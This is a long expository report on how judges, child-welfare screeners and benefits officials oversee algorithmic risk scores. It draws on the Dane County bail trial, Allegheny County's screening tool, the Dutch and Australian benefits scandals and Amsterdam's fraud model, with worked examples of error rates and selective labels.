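Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, a score flags 60% of the reoffenders (its recall), and half of the people it flags reoffend (its precision). It would wrongly flag 240 of the 600 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 40%, and 120 of the 800 in the second, or 15%. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can give both groups the same precision, the same recall and the same rate of wrongful flags.

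Eleven studies mostly found that pretrial scores predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three found that the scores predicted less well for defendants of colour. But according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this finding is based on whether flagged people reoffend equally often in each group. The score in the example above passes that test but wrongly flags one group far more often.

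### Outcomes that nobody observes

To compare a risk score with judges, researchers need to know which makes fewer mistakes, but court records show only some of the mistakes. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 200. The records show which of the 800 missed court or were arrested again, but not what the 200 would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions select which cases have a known outcome.

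The judge may have jailed the 200 because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness described in the police statement. If so, they were more dangerous than released people with the same scores, and assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike makes an algorithm that would have released the 200 look safer than it is.

Judges may also have aims other than preventing crime. A judge who gives a long sentence to someone unlikely to reoffend may be punishing a serious offence rather than misjudging the risk. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying decisions where judges are legally required to consider only risk.

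Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, partly avoided the selective labels problem. They used bail decisions from a place where courts assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 900, whose behaviour is on record, and use an algorithm to select the 100 it rates riskiest for jail. That leaves 800 to compare with the strict judge's 800. Because the cases were assigned at random, a lower rate of missed court dates among the algorithm's 800 would mean that the algorithm was better at selecting whom to jail.

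This comparison does not cover the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues tried different assumptions about how such people would have behaved if released.

Their simulation found that an algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

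The study also suggests where judges go wrong. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistencies.

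Rambachan (2024), a later study of the same data, was more cautious. It estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing their decisions where they made those mistakes improved results, but whether replacing all human decisions would help depended on how one weighed the two kinds of error. Laboratory studies comparing members of the public with a score have also had mixed results.

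### A randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers at Harvard ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 to test whether judges decide better with a risk score. They describe it as the first randomised trial of its kind in criminal justice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

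*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) is the latest analysis of judges' accuracy. It covers 1,891 hearings, around 40% of the cases in the trial, with 943 held without the score and 948 with it.

A judge in these hearings can be too lenient, releasing a defendant without bail who then commits a new crime, or too harsh, requiring bail from a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can count only the lenient errors, because once a judge sets bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. This is true even of defendants who pay and go free, since the risk of losing that money may change how they behave.

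Randomisation solves part of this problem. The counts that Imai and colleagues published illustrate how, but they are not the final estimates because the researchers later updated the data slightly.

| | Without the score (943 hearings) | With the score (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
| No bail, new crime recorded (too lenient) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| No bail, no new crime recorded (correct) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
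| Bail required (unknown mix of correct and too harsh) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Everyone who would have stayed out of trouble without bail was either correctly released or needlessly given bail:

share who would stay out of trouble = share correctly released + share needlessly given bail

Nobody knows the total on the left. But the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with how a defendant behaves, so the total should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the score raises the share correctly released, it must therefore lower the share needlessly given bail by the same amount:

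change in needless bail = share correctly released without the score − share correctly released with it

Here the difference is 52.4% − 53.1%, a fall of 0.7 percentage points. Lenient errors fell by 1.1 points, so the combined fall was about 1.7 points, calculated from unrounded figures. The judge's actual error rate remains unknown. Without the score, it could be from about 22%, if every defendant given bail would otherwise have committed a crime, to about 48%, if none would have.

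The argument also assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case does not change decisions in others. The first assumption is probably safe, although lawyers on both sides also saw the printout and a defence lawyer could have mentioned it to a client. The second is less certain, because the same judges handled both groups and could have learned from the printouts which facts to look for. That would have made their decisions in the two groups more alike, hiding some of the score's effect. To make the second assumption more credible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first case.

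### What changed when judges saw the score

Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of hearings without the printout and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement therefore had nothing to do with the printout, because judges already looked at much of the same information, such as the defendant's criminal record, and often reached the same answer. Judges released 705 people without bail in each group, so the score seems to have changed who received bail much more than how many did.

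Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy, either overall or for men, women, white or non-white defendants. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but a small benefit could easily have gone undetected in the interim data. A simple calculation from the counts above gives the fall of 1.7 points a standard error of about 3.7, so the result is compatible with no effect, a modest improvement or some harm. The published analysis adjusts for defendants' characteristics, which should make it somewhat more precise.

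The rise in agreement also limits how much the score could have helped. If the score only moved judges towards its recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), makes a large hidden benefit less likely. It again found that judges moved modestly towards the recommendations. For defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, judges released 45% without bail when they had the printout and 58% when they did not. But defendants committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The report also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates,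 days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. People with high risk scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. However, selective labels may account for some of this. If judges tended to detain high-scoring defendants who looked risky for other reasons, the high-scoring defendants they released would have been safer than their scores suggested.

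The second explanation is that bail made little difference to how defendants behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it, and that the rest would act the same way whatever the judge decided. If so, even a perfect score could not have reduced crime by much.

This also complicates Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure of accuracy. They count bail as correct if the defendant would have committed a crime without it, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. A judge could therefore become more accurate on their measure without preventing any crime. They acknowledge this limitation, which they could remove only by making stronger assumptions.

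Before these results were available, Dane County planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The final report came four years later and found no harm, so the decision probably did little damage. But once random assignment ended, the county could no longer tell whether the score helped as judges and policing changed.

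### Letting the score or an LLM decide

Judges decided every case in the trial, but researchers can still estimate what would have happened if the PSA had decided instead. The preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations.

| Hearings without the printout | PSA recommends release | PSA recommends bail |
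|---|---|---|
| Judge releases without bail | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires bail | 89 | 149 |

Only the 284 disagreements matter for this comparison. The judges released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the records show which of them committed a crime. The judges required bail from 89 people for whom the PSA recommended release, and nobody knows what those people would have done without it. Researchers can therefore calculate only a range for the difference, but they can still sometimes tell which decisions included more harsh errors. If more than 89 of the 195 committed no crime, following the PSA would have led to more harsh errors than the judges made, even if everyone in the group of 89 could safely have gone free.

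Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have meant requiring bail needlessly from substantially more people than the judges did, with no clear difference in lenient errors. When the outcome was any new crime, the judges did better overall if a needless bail requirement counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a lenient error. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. The case against the PSA was stronger for violent crime, where the threshold in the preprint is 0.35. Only about one defendant in 20 commits a violent crime, so a harsh rule leads to many needless bail requirements for each crime it correctly predicts.

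The PSA made more harsh errors partly because it recommended bail in 36% of these hearings, whereas the judges required it in 25%. The difference in errors depends on the cut-off in the county's formula as well as on how well the score ranks people. If the cut-off had been set so that the PSA recommended bail as often as the judges required it, the PSA would have made fewer harsh errors than it did. Comparing the two at equal rates would show more clearly whether the judges or the score were better at choosing which defendants should pay bail.

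The researchers also tested an LLM, which did no better. They gave Llama 3 the facts used to calculate the PSA and told it to consider the risk of unnecessary incarceration when choosing between release and bail. In every group of defendants, it too would have required bail needlessly from substantially more people than the judges did. Llama 3 is an old model and was not given the police statements or the lawyers' arguments. A newer model with the full file might do better, but it might also repeat the judges' mistake of giving the current charge too much weight.

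Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for types of case in which the score would help. The best simple rule they found was to show it only for defendants who had relatively high scores for both missed court dates and new crime, as well as the flag for violence. This rule would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### Which overrides help

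Overriding a risk score can improve a decision if the judge knows something the score leaves out, or make it worse if the judge reacts to something that has little to do with risk. In Dane County, judges' decisions that differed from the recommendation were not clearly better when they had seen it than when they had not.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that the value of overriding an algorithm's advice depends on the judge. They used the random assignment of cases to compare 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. To find out why, they searched case reports for details the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or the offence had aggravating circumstances.

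The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges seemed to use it well. The evidence is suggestive because it covers only 62 judges, and it does not show whether training could make the less successful judges more successful.

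Overrides can also introduce unequal treatment. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from sentencing recommendations more leniently for some defendants, depending on characteristics such as age, marital status and employment. Their departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The recommendations also had less influence over time, whereas we would expect more if judges were becoming dependent on them. Overrides of child-welfare scores raise similar questions about what information staff have that the software lacks.

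Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and they find no sign of over-reliance. One analysis of 22 observational studies linked the scores to less incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63, and slightly less reoffending, with an odds ratio of 0.85. If 40% of people would otherwise go to jail, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often change other policies when they introduce a score, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effects. The trial in Dane County avoided that problem and found no change in the number of days that defendants spent in jail.

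### Why the simulation and the trial disagree

Much of the apparent contradiction between Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation and the Dane County trial comes from what they compared. The simulation replaced the judge, so the algorithm's choices took effect every time. In the trial, judges could ignore the recommendation, and about a quarter of their decisions still went against it. A court should not expect the simulated gains if its judges follow the advice only when they already agree with it.

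The fairer comparison is between the simulated algorithm and the PSA acting alone, and their results do conflict. The simulated algorithm did better than judges, whereas the PSA made harsh errors more often than judges did. One possible reason is that Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more complex model for the purpose, while the PSA adds up points for a few facts. However, studies disagree about whether complex models predict crime much better than simple ones. The cut-off may matter more, since the simulation could hold the jailing rate steady, while the PSA recommended bail more often than the judges did.

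The courts also differed. The judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' study had to consider only the risk that defendants would flee or be arrested again, whereas Dane County's judges also had to consider factors such as ties to the community. The trial took place in one county. Judges elsewhere may have more room for improvement, and a score might help more where they differ widely in whom they jail.

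Any court that wants to learn from its own overrides will face the selective labels problem again. If a judge releases someone despite a high risk score and that person commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. But nobody finds out when a judge jails someone with a low score who would have turned up for trial. Ranking judges by their visible mistakes would therefore give them a reason to jail more people.

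## Flagging families and benefit claimants for investigation

Welfare agencies often use risk scores to decide which families or benefit claimants to investigate, whereas a judge deals with every defendant whether or not the court uses a score. A family with a low score may never meet an investigator, and a claimant with a high score may have to hand over bank statements. The selective labels problem from bail decisions also arises here, because an agency learns most about the people it chose to investigate.

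### What staff see at each step

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a narrow model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in child protection since August 2016. People who are worried about a child call a hotline, where staff known as screeners handle the calls. State law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse, but most calls concern matters such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. For these, screeners can recommend for or against an investigation, and the AFST gives them a score to consider. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the process.

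| Step | What happens | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The county links data from child protection, courts, the jail and other services | Everything, though screeners may lack time to read it in detail |
| Score | The model estimates the risk for each child in the home | One number from 1 to 20, for the child at highest risk |
| Threshold | A score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under, makes investigation the default | A high-risk notice in place of the number |
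| Screening decision | The screener recommends and a supervisor decides | The caller's account, the records and the score or notice |
| Investigation | A different caseworker visits the family | The allegations, but not the score |

The model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page for the public, describes this as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". But removal is not the same as harm, because a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and removal depends on what caseworkers and judges decide as well as on what parents do. If caseworkers in the past were too quick to remove children from certain kinds of family, a model trained on their decisions will tend to rate such families as risky.

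Old records can also affect a family for years. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data analysis group, examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, which was concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. A parent who has stopped drinking or found a better flat still cannot delete a past spell of psychiatric treatment from the county's database.

### When most flags are false

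Even an accurate model wrongly flags many people when it searches for something rare. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them, or 2,000, are committing fraud. A model with a sensitivity of 80% flags 1,600 of the 2,000. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags a tenth of the 98,000 honest claimants, or 9,800 people. Only 14% of the 11,400 people flagged are committing fraud.

The agency can change this by moving the threshold. The table shows roughly what would happen if the scores of honest and fraudulent claimants followed bell curves of the same width.

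| | Lower threshold | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 42% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 1,800 | 1,600 | 840 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 19,600 | 9,800 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 14% | 46% |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 200 | 400 | 1,160 |

Lowering the threshold catches 200 more fraudulent claimants and sends investigators to 9,800 more honest ones, or 49 for each extra fraud. The agency can record the money it recovers, but the honest claimants lose time, worry, and may miss rent if the agency stops their payments while it investigates. Raising the threshold spares most of these people, but taxpayers bear the cost of 760 more undetected frauds. In child protection, a child suffers when a case is missed, so an agency may reasonably accept more false flags there, although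 an investigation can frighten an innocent family.

This model is also better than most agencies can expect. Its AUC would be about 0.93, well above that of any of the court scores.

An investigation should clear the honest claimants, but investigators also make mistakes. If they recognised 90% of the real frauds among the 11,400 flagged claimants and wrongly found fraud in 5% of the honest cases, they would be right about 1,440 frauds and wrong about 490 honest people. About a quarter of the people found to have committed fraud would be innocent.

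Los Angeles County had the same problem with a child-welfare pilot that ended in 2014. The model correctly flagged 171 of the highest-risk cases but produced 3,829 false positives, so about 4% of its flags were right, according to Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), a critical series that cites the county's 2017 report. The county dropped the project. The series also describes a tool in Illinois that gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury. If those probabilities had been accurate, about 3,700 would have died or been seriously injured. The state's child-welfare director shut the tool down in 2017.

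### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

For about the first 17 months of the AFST's use, a technical fault made some of the database queries that supplied the model wrongly return zeros. The model therefore missed parts of families' histories, and screeners saw the wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the decisions on 11,802 referrals. This natural experiment is unusually valuable because researchers could not ethically show staff false scores about real children on purpose.

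Staff took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among referrals whose correct score was high enough for a "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. A supervisor could override the label, despite its name.

Staff investigated 66% of all the referrals that carried this label on screen and 57% of those that carried it wrongly, so they followed wrong labels less often than right ones. Some of the investigations that followed wrong labels may still have been justified, since most wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and a family just below the cut-off could still be a cause for concern.

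Screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among referrals shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. Investigators do not see the score, so this is good evidence that the screeners had noticed real problems.

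Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high than with scores that were too low, except at the very top of the scale. One possible reason is that when a score is too low, screeners can find something definite in the records, such as the earlier removal of a child, but when it is too high they have to notice that nothing in the records supports it.

Staff could correct the scores because they knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's true history. They had also done the job for years without a score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners wrote their recommendation before running the tool, so they began with their own judgement.

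Staff corrected individual cases without discovering the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed it if the tool had shown the facts behind each score. But staff might also have trusted that display, stopped opening the records, and so missed more of the errors.

The comparison is limited because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured decisions mainly against the correct score, which is only a prediction. Staff and the model drew on the same records, so we would expect some agreement even if both were wrong about a family. The results are therefore stronger evidence that staff kept reading the records than of how often staff were right.

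Other evidence suggests that child-welfare staff do not follow scores blindly. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on old data and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. This protects families from faulty scores but limits how much good ones can help.

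### Racial gaps in who gets investigated

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the AFST with those that would have resulted if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
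| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Staff roughly halved the gap that the tool would have produced alone. This comparison is hypothetical, because the county has never let the tool decide alone. It also uses a cut-off of 15, which gives one of the largest gaps of those tested, but the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off. In interviews, staff said that they considered the whole referral and allowed for the tool's limitations.

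The first two rows are less reassuring than they look, because on these figures the county investigated a larger share of both Black and white children. The gap narrowed by about two points because the rate rose more for white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who selected and counted cases differently, found a slight fall for Black children and a slight rise for white children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 referrals over a longer period, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the change came from high-risk referrals, where investigation is the default. This suggests that the default made staff more consistent, which would also explain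 why racial gaps varied less between screeners after 2016.

Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team that built the tool. Their method assumes that the racial gap would have continued its earlier trend without the tool. They checked the earlier trends, and for removals they also compared neglect cases with abuse cases, which the county investigates regardless of the score. These checks are sensible, but the county did not introduce the tool at random, so some other change in 2016 could have contributed.

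Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a study the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, and lists reductions in the racial gap of 32% for investigations and 100% for removals. Neither reduction was statistically significant. The period after the change also included the first year of the pandemic, which altered how teachers and doctors came across children at risk.

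The best causal evidence comes from Colorado, where Grimon and Mills randomised whether child-protection workers could see a similar score. In *Better Together?* (2025), they found that access to the score narrowed the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that access reduced hospital admissions for injuries, perhaps because the score freed workers to concentrate on other details in the allegations. These results are more encouraging than those of the Dane County bail trial. However, Black children made up only 4% of those in the Colorado system, compared with about half of referrals in Allegheny.

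### The tool's present status

Allegheny County says it still uses the AFST. It has revised the model several times, and the model stopped counting a family's use of public assistance in late 2018.

A lawsuit may reveal more about how staff use the tool. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes such tools, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a disabled couple's claim that the county took their child because of their disabilities. The family's lawyers say a caseworker told them "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". Caseworkers are not supposed to see the score, so if this account is true, the county failed to keep screening and investigation apart. The US Department of Justice had also been looking into the tool's treatment of disabled people, but NCCPR did not know whether that inquiry was still open. Families cannot easily raise such problems because they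 and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

More agencies may soon adopt similar tools. Project Milk Carton reports that in July 2026 the US government closed applications for a $6 million programme to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare.

### The Dutch and Australian benefits scandals

Critics often mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme together as failures of automation, but the two governments automated different things.

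The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs. From 2013, it used a model to give applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials had to review the highest-scoring applications without being told why the model had selected them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

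Officials themselves stopped payments and demanded back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes such as a missing document or a small unpaid share of the childcare fee. They also investigated entire childcare agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule on repayment until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

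Robodebt compared income records rather than making predictions. From 2016, its software checked the annual income employers had reported to the tax office against the fortnightly income people had declared while claiming benefits. If the figures did not match, it sent a letter asking the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not find old payslips, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

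Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits and calculate a debt, even though the records and the division were correct.

Before Robodebt, staff checked such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme removed most of that work and left claimants to prove that they owed nothing. A federal judge said in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not appear to comply with the law.

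A human reviewer would therefore have made more difference in Australia than in the Netherlands. Anyone who looked at the woman's payslips could have cancelled her debt, if the agency had let them reject the averaging. Dutch officials already reviewed each selected application. Better-informed officials might have cleared more parents, but those who had made a small mistake would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

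### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department wanted to avoid another scandal. According to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city aimed to investigate fewer applicants for social assistance, find problems in a higher share of those it did investigate, and treat vulnerable groups fairly, rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an analysis by investigative journalists, based on the model's code and results the city calculated for them.

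The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about each application, none of which stated the applicant's sex or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

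| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. To do this, it retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had not merited investigation and less to those in which they had. It did the reverse for Western applicants.

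In tests, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents.

The city then used the new model on real applications in the summer of 2023. An employee checked each label, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, and the share that found a problem was about the same as under the old process. In November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

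Base rates help to explain the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases used to train the model had merited investigation, but under the old process staff flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. If 7% was also the share who merited investigation, and the original model had kept the same sensitivity and specificity for Dutch applicants (about 44% and 74% on the figures above), the share of its flags that were right would have fallen from 60% to about 11%. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

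The city stopped after a few months because it had measured the results and took them seriously. The model had entirely replaced the old first screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants. The city could have learned more by sending a randomly chosen half of the applications through the old process.

### Working conditions that make oversight possible

*How context matters* (2025), an article about frontline staff in welfare administration, points out that earlier research on whether people can oversee such systems concentrated on their cognitive limitations, such as automation bias. The experience of these agencies suggests that the circumstances in which staff work also matter. Allegheny's screeners could consult evidence that did not come from the score, whereas the Dutch officials did not know what had made an application suspicious. A screener who disagreed with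 a high score also had a supervisor who could overrule it. Supervisors did so for 21% of the children with the "mandatory" label, according to Cheng and colleagues.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, recommend that benefits agencies give reviewers training, relevant information, time to analyse each decision and the power to overturn it. They also want someone to have the power to suspend the whole system, which neither an Allegheny screener nor a Dutch official had. They acknowledge that research does not yet show which form of oversight works best for benefits, so they based their list partly on the experience of people who have challenged these systems.

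Time is the condition least likely to be met, because agencies often buy these tools to save on staff. The time available for each flag also depends on the threshold. In the fraud example, 20 reviewers each working 1,600 hours a year would have about 2.8 hours for each of the 11,400 flags. If a manager lowered the threshold without hiring anyone, the reviewers would have an hour and a half for each flag, and a larger share of the people they investigated would be innocent.

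Screeners' experience may be harder to preserve. The screeners who corrected the AFST's wrong scores had learned to read a family's records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired since would correct such errors as well. Allegheny County could find out by withholding the score on randomly selected calls and comparing the decisions of newer and longer-serving staff.

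## Designing human review that catches errors

A reviewer can reduce errors by correcting the machine's mistakes, but can also add errors by changing outputs that were right. The result depends on the machine's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct (*c*), and the share of its right outputs that they wrongly change (*f*):

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

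Suppose a benefits office's software gets 10% of claims wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those errors. If the reviewers also change 5% of the right outputs to wrong ones, the error rate falls to 8.5%. If they do this to 8% of the right outputs, the error rate rises to 11.2%, and the office would have made fewer mistakes without reviewers. This small increase has a large effect because there are nine right outputs for every wrong one.

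Review therefore reduces errors only if *f* is below *ec* ÷ (1 − *e*), which is 6.7% in this example. This limit falls as the software improves. With a new version that got 2% of claims wrong, reviewers who still caught 60% of errors and spoiled 5% of correct outputs would raise the error rate from 2% to 5.7%.

The formula counts every error equally, so an office that considers a wrongly refused claim worse than a small overpayment should calculate the two separately. The office also needs to measure all three figures, because it cannot infer any of them from the fact that staff check every output.

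### Do people trust an algorithm more than an expert?

Automation bias would lower *c*, because reviewers would accept more of the wrong outputs. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

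The researchers told about half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and told the rest that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate. In the second and third experiments, they also gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. They did this to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

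| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Citizens, first study (605) | Citizens, second study (904) | Civil servants (1,345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch surname | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan surname | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The last two rows combine both sources of advice and include only participants of Dutch descent.

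Citizens trusted the algorithm about as much as the consultants, and civil servants trusted it less. In every group, most people followed the written evaluation. But that evaluation was only a few lines long and appeared on the same screen as the score. A caseworker may have to find the contrary evidence deep in a long file, and may not know that it exists. The experiments suggest that people use such evidence when someone puts it in front of them, which is a reason to show it beside the machine's output. They provide little evidence about whether people would look for it themselves.

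Citizens were more likely to follow a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan surname, whichever source the score came from. The evidence is modest, since the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test. If the effect is real, reviewers would catch fewer errors that harm minorities, and an office could have a good average *c* even though its review fails the people most likely to need it.

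Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because of when they took part rather than their profession. They participated in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, whereas the citizens had taken part almost a year earlier. About a third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the algorithm's scores were about as influential as the consultants'. The scandal may have made officials more careful, but it is not known how long such an effect lasts.

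### Reviewers who know no more than the machine

The school-board task had no correct answer, so it could not show whether people's overrides improved decisions. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and describe the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs). The students read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or a person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average.

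The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate as it stood, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. With that option, they also felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust badly wrong estimates than slightly wrong ones, and when they did adjust a badly wrong one, they tended to change it less.

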